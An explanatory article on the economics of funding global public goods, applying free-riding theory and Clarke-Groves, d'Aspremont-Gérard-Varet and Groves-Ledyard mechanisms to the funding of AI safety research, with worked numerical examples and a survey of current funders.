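# Mechanism Design for Funding Global Public Goods, with AI Safety Research as the Case

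## Public goods and why too little of them is supplied

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people, each with information the others lack, reach a good collective result. One of its oldest problems is how to pay for public goods. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can withhold from those who do not pay. National defence and clean air are the usual examples. A global public good benefits most of the world, so no single government covers everyone who gains. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are the standard case. Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) may be another, though how well it fits the definition is debatable.

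People benefit from a public good whether or not they pay for it, so many wait for others to pay. Economists call this free riding. If enough people do it, the good is underfunded even when everyone would gladly have paid a share to have more of it.

### The two properties

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the first half of the modern definition of a public good in 1954, when he described goods that "all enjoy in common". Economists now call this property non-rivalry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it, but both can listen to the same symphony. Richard Musgrave added the second half, non-excludability, in 1959. A good is non-excludable if its owner cannot stop others from using it. A streetlight meets this condition, but a field does not, because a landowner can keep people out. Textbooks now require a public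 good to be both non-rival and non-excludable. Fish stocks are not public goods under this definition because each catch leaves fewer fish for others, and neither is a film in a cinema, because the cinema can sell tickets.

Few real goods fully meet the definition. In a 1955 passage reproduced in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*, Samuelson gave an outdoor circus and national defence as examples, and called his model a "strong polar case" in which each person consumes the total. The economist Stephen Enke objected that highways, hospitals and libraries get worse as more people use them. According to Hammond's history of the theory, *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson conceded the point and replied that most government activity blends the public and the private.

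Excludability also changes with technology and law. Anyone with a receiver could listen to analogue radio, while digital broadcasters can shut out people who have not paid, and a patent lets its holder stop others from using an idea. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, go further, describing publicness as a social choice in most cases. One way to fund a public good is therefore to restrict access and charge for it, but this turns away people who could have used the good at no cost to anyone.

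### How much is enough

A person buying bread gains by buying more until the last loaf is worth just what it costs. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit at once, so the value of that unit is the sum of what it is worth to each person. The efficient amount is therefore the one at which the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each person) equals the marginal cost (what that unit costs to produce). This is called Samuelson's condition. Adding up benefits in this way was not entirely new, and Samuelson credited earlier writers on public finance, among them Knut Wicksell and Erik Lindahl.

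A small example shows how far voluntary payment can fall short. Three developers, companies that train the most advanced AI models, can all use the results of a common research fund of size F, in millions of dollars. Each gains 2a√F, where a stands for how much the research matters to that developer: 3 for the first, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. The square root builds in diminishing returns, since four times the money only doubles the benefit. One more dollar in the fund adds a/√F to a developer's gain, and it costs one dollar. Samuelson's condition is then

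(3 + 2 + 1)/√F = 1,

which gives √F = 6 and F = 36.

When each developer decides for itself, it compares each dollar it spends with its own gain and ignores the gains of the other two. It therefore wants a/√F = 1, or F = a². The first developer wants a fund of 9, the second 4 and the third 1. Once the first has paid in 9, another dollar is worth only about 67 cents to the second and 33 cents to the third, so neither adds anything. The fund stops at 9, a quarter of the efficient level.

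| Developer | a | Fund it would pay for alone | Net gain when the first pays 9 | Net gain at F = 36, with costs shared in proportion to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | | 27 | 36 |

In the last column the developers pay 18, 12 and 6. Their combined net gain rises from 27 to 36, but the whole increase goes to the first developer, which had been paying for everybody. The other two gain the same amount as they would by free riding. Each would gain more by staying out while the other two developers agreed to pay. If the first and second raised 25, the efficient amount for the two of them, the third would gain 10 without spending anything.

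This lopsided result is typical of goods for which contributions simply add up. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost then pays for everything and the rest free ride. It also shows that the total can be even smaller when the parties decide in turn. If the first developer can visibly commit to paying nothing, the second does best to put in 4, which shrinks the fund to 4 but raises the first developer's gain from 9 to 12.

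People in laboratory experiments are more generous than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a typical experiment in which each of ten students receives €10 and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so a student gets back only 20 cents of each euro they give, and a purely self-interested student would give nothing. Contributions are usually between 40% and 60% of the social optimum, and they fall as the game repeats, though never to zero. The fund of 9 is thus probably too pessimistic a forecast for individuals with small sums at stake. It is less certain that a company answerable to shareholders, or a finance ministry, would be as generous.

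### When the good is global

Within a country, the usual remedy is taxation, because a government can make free riders pay along with everyone else. But it works only as far as the government's authority extends. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin 2021), an International Monetary Fund explainer, sorts public goods by reach: a firework display serves those within sight of it, national defence serves a country, and some goods serve the world.

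The funders of a global public good are states, and no higher authority can compel them to pay. Each state also tends to count only the benefits to its own residents. If the three developers were three states, each could run a perfect tax system at home and the fund would still reach only 9. The shortfall grows with the number of beneficiaries. Adding a fourth state with a = 1 raises the efficient fund from 36 to 49 but leaves the voluntary fund at 9.

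The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) argues that the strong incentive to free ride is the fundamental reason countries have struggled to agree on large cuts in emissions. He adds that free riding also occurs across generations, since the present generation enjoys the consumption that high emissions allow while later generations bear the damage. Those later generations cannot take part in the negotiations or pay for a better outcome.

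Agreement between states must also usually be unanimous, at least among those it binds, because a treaty does not oblige a state that refuses to join. Each government can hold out for a smaller share of the cost, and the project may collapse while they bargain. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives a historical parallel. English villages decided to enclose open fields and drain marshland much earlier than French villages, arguably because French villages required unanimity on such questions. English villages could override objectors, but states have not given anyone that power over themselves.

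### How contributions combine

Contributions to the research fund add up, but contributions to other public goods can combine differently. *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2021) lists how contributions combine as one of four properties that shape supply, along with non-rivalry, non-excludability and how far the benefits spread. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives to the usual sum, in which supply depends on the smallest contribution (weakest-link) or the largest (best-shot). In a further case, the good is supplied only if contributions reach a threshold.

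The climate benefit of cutting emissions depends on the total cut across all countries. A tonne cut in one country helps as much as a tonne cut in any other, so each country can hope that others will make the cuts.

A sea dyke around an island is a weakest link if each landowner maintains one stretch, because the water comes in at the lowest point. Free riding is self-defeating here because an owner who builds less gets less protection. Varian finds that when all the parties are alike, the best voluntary outcome is also the efficient one. But nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour, so the owners can get stuck at a low level, even at zero. The owner who cares least also limits the level of protection for everyone. If the developers' research were a weakest link, with F equal to the smallest of their three payments, the third would stop at 1 although the efficient payment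 is 4 each. The shortfall would then come from unequal interest rather than free riding.

In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts. Varian gives the example of a city behind several walls, where only the highest wall matters. The search for a cure is somewhat similar, since patients need the best drug and gain little from the others. It is efficient for one party to do all the work, but each party would prefer that another do it.

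A threshold good yields nothing until contributions cover a fixed cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If one must pay the full 150 when the other declines, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100, so both decline and the station isn't built. If each can contribute only 75, the station needs both contributions, so Sally is better off paying as long as she expects Bob to pay. If she expects him not to, she keeps her money. Whether a threshold good is funded therefore depends largely on whether each contribution is necessary and whether the contributors trust one another.

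Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* derives from theory that free riding is worst under best shot and mildest under weakest link, and confirms this ranking in experiments where the subjects moved in turn. Varian treats best shot as equivalent to the sum. The developers' example supports Harrison and Hirshleifer. Either rule can end with the first developer paying 9 alone, but best shot has another stable outcome, in which the second pays 4 and the first pays nothing. Under the sum rule, the first would top the 4 up to 9. Under best shot a top-up is useless, so the first would have to spend the full 9 itself for a net gain of 9, which is less than the 12 it already gets for free.

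### Hidden values and the design of rules

An organiser who knew how much each developer valued the research could set the fund at 36 and bill the developers. But only the developers know their values, so the organiser has to ask them. Suppose it promises to apply Samuelson's condition to the reported values and charge each developer in proportion to its report. If the other two answer honestly, the third gains 6 by reporting its true value and 10 by reporting zero. When every developer chooses its best report given the others, they report values of 8/3, 2/3 and 0 instead of 3, 2 and 1, and the fund comes to about 11 instead of 36.

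Samuelson described this difficulty in 1954, writing that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" and to feign less interest in a collective activity than he really has. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reads the passage as a conjecture that no way of allocating resources can guarantee an efficient level of public goods. According to Hammond, Samuelson's problem was how to find the efficient level, which he did not doubt existed. He considered training citizens to report honestly how much they value public goods, but he doubted that they would keep doing so and offered no workable alternative.

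The economist Leonid Hurwicz supplied the tools for testing the conjecture. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages to one another or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. For a public good, the mechanism is the set of rules that turns what participants report or pay into a decision and a set of payments. Tax schedules and charity appeals with matched donations both fit this definition, so economists can use it to compare very different institutions.

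In 1972 Hurwicz added incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully. The stronger version makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a participant whatever the others do. The weaker version requires only that truthful reporting be a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each participant's choice is best on average, given their beliefs about the others' information and behaviour. Designers can achieve more under the weaker version, but the mechanism then depends on what participants believe about one another.

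The number of possible mechanisms is unlimited, but the revelation principle makes the search manageable. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, where participants are simply asked for their private information, in which honesty is an equilibrium and leads to the same outcome. Suppose that under some scheme every participant does best by reporting half of their true value. The organiser can instead ask for true values and halve them. A participant who gained by lying under the new scheme could also have gained by changing their report under the old one, but that report was already the best they could make. Economists can therefore learn what any mechanism could achieve by studying only the direct mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the principle leaves a gap, because a mechanism with the desired equilibrium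 may also have worse ones, and participants may settle on one of those.

Truthful reports don't guarantee that the good will be paid for, so a mechanism also needs budget balance, meaning that the payments collected equal the cost of the good. A deficit requires an outside funder, and a surplus takes money from participants that buys them nothing. Where nobody can compel payment, the mechanism must also satisfy the participation constraint, which requires that joining leaves nobody worse off.

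A designer can easily secure truthfulness, balance or voluntary joining by giving up one of the others. If every developer pays a flat 12 and the fund spends the 36, developers have no reason to lie because their reports don't affect what they pay. The accounts balance, but the third developer's net gain drops from 6 to zero, so it will not join. If developers instead pay in proportion to the values they report, the accounts still balance, and a developer that reports zero pays nothing and so loses nothing by joining. But developers then report false values, and the fund is about 11. If an outside donor covers the entire 36, no developer has a reason to lie or stay away, but the developers' payments cover none of the cost. Mechanisms for funding public goods try to meet all three demands and still reach the efficient level, which theorists have proved impossible in a large class of cases.

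## How far AI safety research is a global public good

The earlier example assumed that all three developers could use the results of one research fund. Actual AI safety research, which studies how to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, only partly fits that assumption. Some findings are published, but companies keep others private.

Safety itself is a global public good, like a stable climate, because a low risk of catastrophe benefits everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing towards it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the computing power, money and specialist staff used in safety research are all rival and excludable, though the knowledge they produce often is neither.

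### Four types of research

| Type | Rival? | Can a developer keep it secret? | Does it help the developer's own product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | No | Only before publication | Often |
| Evaluations | No, but leaked test questions lose their value | Yes, unless the test is a public standard | Partly, by revealing faults |
| Incident data | No | Easily | Yes, but disclosure can hurt the company |
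| Work on one company's model | The findings are not, but staff and access are | Yes | Yes, directly |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is an example of how a published method spreads. Researchers described it in 2017, and developers have since refined it extensively and still rely on it (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private investors put less into ideas than society would like because others can copy them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the release of AI models, applies this argument to such work. A developer can delay the copying by not publishing. Blomquist and colleagues expect most safety knowledge to get out eventually because the field usually posts papers and code openly, but companies could stop doing so.

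Evaluations test what a model can do and how safely it behaves. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a test that serves as a public standard is non-rival and non-excludable. Researchers, regulators and business customers all use the results, and whoever paid for the test cannot charge them all. The cost also keeps rising, because a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between models and needs replacing. Some tests would lose their value if they were fully public, since a model that has trained on the questions can score well without the ability they are meant to measure. Evaluators therefore have reason to share their methods and results but withhold the questions.

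Records of failures and near misses are as useful to a second developer as to the first, but they are the easiest of the four to hide. Often only the company involved knows what happened, and disclosure can damage its reputation or bring lawsuits. Trout describes a parallel in nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. So voluntary sharing is unlikely to produce a full record. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the US government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave one of its members the job of setting up incident reporting.

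Work on a single company's model is the furthest from a public good. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, attacks it to find weaknesses and monitors it in use. Outsiders often cannot repeat any of this because they lack access. For example, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a model that Anthropic had assessed but not released. Others still get some of the benefit, because bystanders suffer fewer accidents and Anthropic's own report included recommendations for the whole industry. *Position* proposes to widen access by requiring developers to release small "analog" versions of their large models, each of which would take one extra training run. Outside researchers could then use the small models to develop methods for the large ones. The benefit depends on how well findings from the small models carry over to the large ones.

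### What Blomquist and colleagues count as a public good

The sixteen authors come from universities and policy institutes in countries including China, Britain and the United States. They began with earlier international statements, each of which emphasised a different public good. Scientists meeting in Venice in 2024 emphasised safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration of the same year emphasised shared scientific understanding, and a report led by Chinese researchers the capacity to govern AI.

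Blomquist and colleagues sort the candidate public goods into three layers. The technical layer contains the basic safety and reliability of AI systems, along with open evaluation tools and testing frameworks. The knowledge layer contains scientific understanding of AI's capabilities and risks, which may be a public good itself or only a tool for producing one. The institutional layer contains rules and procedures, such as incident response plans. Any country can copy these procedures, but they depend on experts who can serve only a limited number of countries at a time.

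The paper's longer list of candidates also includes equitable capacity to develop AI, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests. These fit the economic definition poorly. Developing AI requires computing power, which the paper classes as rival and excludable, and calling the capacity to develop it "available to all" expresses a goal. The paper presents the list as a starting point for discussion and does not endorse any one version.

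They also name three tensions in treating AI safety as a global public good. One is that the handful of developers and states with most of the power to make AI safe may be less accountable for it if safety becomes everybody's job. Another is that companies may invest less in research if they expect to have to give it away.

Another tension is that some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. The authors consider incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content clearly separable from work on capabilities, but consider alignment research (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), improvements in reliability and some methods of supervising advanced models closely tied to it. The boundary is uncertain even within their report, which first gives interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) as an example of research that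 could enable riskier applications, and later lists it among the work that can be credibly separated. When safety research is closely tied to capabilities, free copying is a drawback, since a state that publishes an advance may strengthen a rival. The authors suggest sharing such work through trusted intermediaries or disclosing only part of it.

How much a developer gives up by doing safety research also depends on how closely that research is entangled with capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Under one of the rules Gan tests, the developer commits a constant share to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work. It gives up little by doing so, unless the safety research also advances capabilities.

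The last tension concerns countries that use AI but do not build the most advanced systems. They bear much of the risk, have little say over it, and may fear that safety requirements will slow their access to the technology. Developing countries raised a similar objection in climate negotiations, and the United Nations climate convention responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". An AI safety fund would also have to decide how much each country owes. Charging every country equally would be hard to defend when so few of them create the risk.

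### Spillovers and fixed costs

Even a developer that cares about safety may leave exploratory research to others. According to Trout, this is because much of the benefit spills over to competitors, and because the cost comes up front and is the same however much the developer sells.

Suppose a research project costs 30 and lowers the cost of accidents by 1 per sale. A single developer with 60 sales would save 60, so it would pay for the project. If three developers shared the 60 sales equally, each would save only 20, so none would pay for it. If one did pay, the other two could copy the result, and the three would still save 60 in total.

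Trout expects this to matter most for research that needs scientific breakthroughs, such as ways of building AI systems with formal safety guarantees. It matters less for small improvements to established methods, because they pay off sooner and in the developer's own product.

Chatbots sometimes invent facts, and some have told customers about company policies that do not exist. These errors are common and customers notice them, so a developer that eliminated them would win business. Trout concludes that competition already pays for much of the work of preventing them. Developers have less commercial reason to prevent rare catastrophes, because a developer that prevents one has little to show its customers. Young companies that must grow quickly to keep their investors have even less reason to spend on this.

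A serious accident may also harm people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or falls on third parties. This problem is separate from spillovers. A developer that kept all its findings secret could still do too little research, because other people would bear much of the harm.

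The argument rests more on theory than on measurement. In the competition research Trout reviews, companies can also spend too much on safety when it lets them take customers from one another. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether concentrated industries control pollution better, and Trout considers the evidence too thin for confident conclusions. For AI, Trout points to reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on the control of future superhuman systems. These cases suggest neglect but do not show how large the shortfall is. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and argues for mandatory cover, though the company did not fund the paper.

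Trout also cites a 2023 survey of machine learning experts, in which 70% said that safety research should have "more" or "much more" priority, up from 68% a year earlier. Fewer chose "much more" when the question gave biased AI decisions as an example of the problems such research addresses. Trout infers that experts thought catastrophic risks especially neglected. Far less money was going into the field at the time, so the survey is weak evidence of whether funding is adequate now.

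### Safety investment in a supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out these incentives for more ordinary harms, such as toxic output and bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risk. The model has one provider, which sells access to a language model, and several competing firms that build it into their services. They might be travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. The parties move in this order:

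1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add.
4. The firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step because each party anticipates the later steps. A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how expensive errors are, β is how quickly errors become rarer with more training, and N is the effective amount of safety data. N equals k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The firm's data counts in full, but the provider's counts only as n^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, because it is less suited to any one firm's business. Each firm has a target for N and makes up any shortfall left by the provider's training with its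 own data.

The provider's training therefore saves every firm some data of its own, which makes the training a public good among the firms. Take eight firms, a cost of 1 for each unit of data, and ρ = 1/2. While the firms are still adding data, the provider's training saves them 8√n in total and costs n. Savings net of cost are greatest at n = 16, where the firms save 32 at a cost of 16. If the provider captures only half of the savings through its fees, it maximizes 4√n − n and stops at n = 4, where the industry's net gain is 12 instead of 16. The firms would gain by paying for the other 12 units together, but each negotiates alone.

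This calculation assumes a fixed subscription fee. If the provider charges per token (the unit of text by which providers bill), it invests even less. The provider is certain to underinvest only while the firms are adding data of their own. If it invests so much that they stop, it may invest more than would maximise the industry's profit.

Firms tend to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and lets it take customers from other firms. The firm gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole doesn't gain when they switch. With eight firms selling moderately similar services (a similarity of 1/2 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas give each firm a target about 1.8 times the level that would maximise joint profit.

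"Too much" means only that the spending reduces the industry's profit. When Tsoy also counts what consumers gain from the firms' output, the firms overinvest only if competition is intense. Neither measure includes the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the model does not show that society gets too much safety from these firms. It suggests that a shortage is most likely where one company's work benefits many others. Tsoy mentions a subsidy to the provider, partly financed by taxes on the companies involved, as a possible remedy.

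### Who pays for the research now

Philanthropy is the best documented source of money for AI safety research. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $160 million for one new research organisation.

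Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. Many of the entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice because it passes from one funder to another, and some of the money pays for things other than research. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation is next with $250 million. It said in June that it was finalising grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

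The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reported that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that growing attention to AI had brought in few new donors. This pattern resembles Varian's result that the party with the most to gain pays while the others free ride. But potential donors may care less about the problem, so the pattern doesn't prove free riding.

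Government spending is harder to add up. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, public money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union were becoming major funders. Philanthropy jumped in 2026 and may have become the larger source again. Several of Coefficient Giving's individual grants are larger than the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million backed by philanthropies and by companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

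The available figures for companies are fragmentary. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This estimate excludes salaries and may not be typical of other weeks or developers. Olson (2026) guesses in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

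Spending figures alone cannot show how large the shortfall is. Under Samuelson's condition, the efficient amount depends on what another dollar of research is worth to everyone it protects, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

### The research developers already fund

Developers pay for safety research and publish some of it. Anthropic has separate teams for alignment, interpretability and testing its models for dangerous capabilities. It also helps fund outside research as a backer of the Alignment Project.

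Some of this work is becoming cheap. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of Claude ran a safety research project on their own, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap the project targeted, using about $18,000 of computing power. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If results like this extend to other safety problems, fixed costs will deter developers less. But agents that can do this work can also run experiments to make AI more capable, so cheaper research won't necessarily give safety an advantage.

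The existence of voluntary funding also doesn't show that there is enough of it. In the three-developer example, the first developer paid without outside pressure, but only a quarter of the efficient amount. The gap may widen as competition grows. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders said the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

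Developers most readily fund safety work that improves their products. Outside money for this work may replace what they would have spent anyway, and where the work also raises capabilities, it may speed up development of the systems that create the risk. The case for common funding is stronger for shared evaluations, incident records and exploratory research on rare catastrophes, because a developer that pays for them alone gets back only a small part of their value.

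## Taxes that make honest reporting pay

Before developers can share the cost of a common set of safety evaluations, someone has to find out how much each one values the evaluations. If developers pay in proportion to the values they report, they will understate them, as in the research fund example. Until about 1970, economists generally believed this problem had no solution. Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973) then described taxes under which honest reporting is a dominant strategy and the group still makes the efficient decision, a result that came as a surprise, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. William Vickrey had published the basic idea in 1961, so economists often call these taxes Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms.

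### The simplest Clarke-Groves tax

Suppose the evaluations cost 12, and three developers, A, B and C, value them at 9, 5 and 2. The values add up to 16, so buying the evaluations would leave the group 4 better off. The simplest version of the mechanism works as follows:

1. Each developer reports a value to the organiser.
2. The organiser buys the evaluations if the reports add up to more than 12.
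3. If the purchase goes ahead, each developer pays 12 minus the sum of the other two reports.

| Developer | Value | Sum of the other two reports | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 14 | −2 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | | 4 | 12 |

C's payment is negative, which means that C receives 2.

B's report determines whether the purchase goes ahead, but not the price B would pay. When A reports 9 and C reports 2, the price to B is 1. Any report above 1 from B secures the evaluations at that price, and any lower report blocks them. B values them at 5, so an honest report secures a purchase it wants. If B's true value were 0.5, an honest report would block the purchase and save B from paying 1 for something worth half as much to it. Exaggerating can only commit B to a purchase it would regret, and understating can only block one it wants. This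 holds whatever A and C report, even if they are lying, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Proposals to exclude a developer's own risk estimate when setting its insurance premium rely on the same separation between report and price.

The tax works because it makes each developer's net gain equal to the whole group's gain. B's net gain, for example, is its own value plus the other two reports, minus the 12 needed. The group's gain is only 4 in total, but each of the three developers receives 4. Their payments therefore raise only 4 of the 12, and an outside funder has to supply the other 8.

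The argument also assumes that a developer's value for the evaluations does not depend on how much money it has left. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, without some restriction of this kind, the only dominant-strategy mechanism in quite general settings is dictatorship, in which one participant always gets its favourite outcome.

### The pivotal version

Clarke's version, the pivotal mechanism, never runs a deficit. Each developer pays an equal share of the cost, here 4, if the purchase goes ahead. A developer pays an additional tax only if its report changes the group's decision.

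After paying its share, A would be 5 better off with the evaluations, B would be 1 better off and C would be 2 worse off. These net values add up to 4, so the purchase goes ahead. The organiser then works out what the group would have decided without each developer. Without A, the net values add up to −1, so the purchase would have failed. A is therefore pivotal and pays a tax of 1, the loss its report imposes on B and C together. The purchase would have gone ahead without B or without C, so neither pays a tax. A developer whose report blocks a purchase that the others want would also be pivotal, and would pay a tax equal to the gain they lose.

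| Developer | Share of cost | Tax | Total payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Total | 12 | 1 | 13 | 3 |

These payments equal those of the simplest version plus an extra charge of 0 for A, 3 for B and 6 for C. Each developer's extra charge depends only on the other two developers' reports. A developer cannot change its own extra charge, so honesty remains a dominant strategy.

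C pays 4 for evaluations it values at 2 and would refuse to join if it could. The payments also total 13, while the evaluations cost only 12, and the organiser cannot simply return the surplus because developers could then gain by understating their values. Suppose it returns a third of A's tax to each developer. If B truthfully reports 5, it receives 0.33. If B reports 2 instead, the purchase still goes ahead, but A's tax rises from 1 to 4 and B's rebate rises to 1.33. C can raise its own rebate to 1 by reporting 0. If both understate, the reports total 11 and the organiser rejects a purchase worth 16.

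The organiser could give the surplus to an outsider, such as a charity. The developers would still report honestly, but they would lose a quarter of their combined gain.

### Why no tax can balance the accounts

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1979 that this conflict is general. If honesty is a dominant strategy and the decision is always efficient, the payments cannot always add up to the cost.

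The example shows why. When values can lie anywhere in a range, every mechanism with these two properties consists of the simplest version plus, for each developer, an extra charge that depends only on the other two reports. If each developer reports either 0 or 6, there are eight possible cases. The reports total more than 12 only when all three developers report 6. Each then pays 12 − 12 = 0 under the simplest version, so the whole cost of 12 is uncovered. To balance the accounts, the extra charges must add up to 12 in that case and to 0 in the other seven.

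We can add the total extra charges from the cases in which one or three developers report 6, and subtract the totals from the cases in which none or two do. A's charge does not depend on A's own report, so its charge in each case where it reports 6 cancels its charge in the matching case where it reports 0. The charges for B and C cancel in the same way, so the result must be 0. But the totals needed for balance give 12, so no set of charges can meet both conditions.

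Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, shows that the conflict persists under a weaker honesty requirement. Honesty need only be each participant's best choice on average when the others are honest, but this must hold for every possible distribution of values in the group. Efficient decisions and a balanced budget are still incompatible when there are three or more participants and the rule treats them all alike.

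### Asking for honesty only on average

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the mechanism's budget by making honest reporting a Bayes-Nash equilibrium instead of a dominant strategy. Kenneth Arrow independently designed a similar mechanism.

Suppose two developers are considering a joint purchase that costs 12. Each developer values it at 10 or 3 with equal probability and knows only its own value. The purchase is worthwhile unless both values are 3. If it goes ahead, each developer pays 6, so before any other payments, a developer that values the purchase at 10 gains 4 and one that values it at 3 loses 3.

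Each developer also receives a bonus from the other, equal to the average effect of its report on the other developer. If a developer reports 10, the purchase always goes ahead, and the other developer gains 4 half of the time and loses 3 half of the time, so the bonus is 0.5. If it reports 3, the purchase goes ahead only if the other developer reports 10, which happens half of the time. The other developer gains 4 in that case and nothing otherwise, so the bonus is 2.

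The table gives a developer's expected net gain when the other is honest. It includes the average of 1.25 that the developer pays towards the other's bonus.

| True value | Report | Bonus received | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.5 | −3.75 |

Honesty is the better choice at both values. The accounts also balance in every case, because the developers pay each other's bonuses. Paying these bonuses does not distort incentives, because a developer's report does not affect the bonus that developer pays. Rebating the pivotal tax fails because developers can influence the tax that funds their own rebates.

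But a developer that values the purchase at 3 expects to lose 0.75 and would rather stay out. Before learning its own value, it would have expected to gain 1.25 and would have signed up. The mechanism therefore needs either compulsory participation or an agreement made before anyone knows their own value. Companies negotiating over safety research usually already have some idea of what they want from it, though.

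The organiser must also know what the developers believe about each other. Suppose it sets the bonuses assuming even odds, but a developer with a value of 10 thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will report 10. Before subtracting the bonus it pays the other, this developer expects 4.5 from an honest report and 5.6 from reporting 3, so it reports 3. If both developers value the purchase at 10 but report 3, they lose a purchase worth 20. Hellwig calls it highly implausible that a designer would know these beliefs.

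### The Groves-Ledyard mechanism

Groves and John Ledyard proposed a different solution in 1977. Participants do not report values. Each one proposes an amount to add to the public good, which may be negative, and the organiser supplies the sum of the proposals. Participant i pays

qX/n + (γ/2) × [((n − 1)/n) × (xᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ²],

where xᵢ is the participant's own proposal, X is the sum of all the proposals, q is the cost of one unit and n is the number of participants. The mean of the others' proposals is μᵢ, and σᵢ² is their variance, with n − 2 as the divisor. The organiser chooses γ, which sets the size of the penalty.

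The formula charges each participant an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty for proposing more or less than the others do on average. It then subtracts a rebate that grows with the disagreement among the others. Participants cannot influence their own rebates. Total penalties equal total rebates, so the payments exactly cover the cost even when participants make mistakes.

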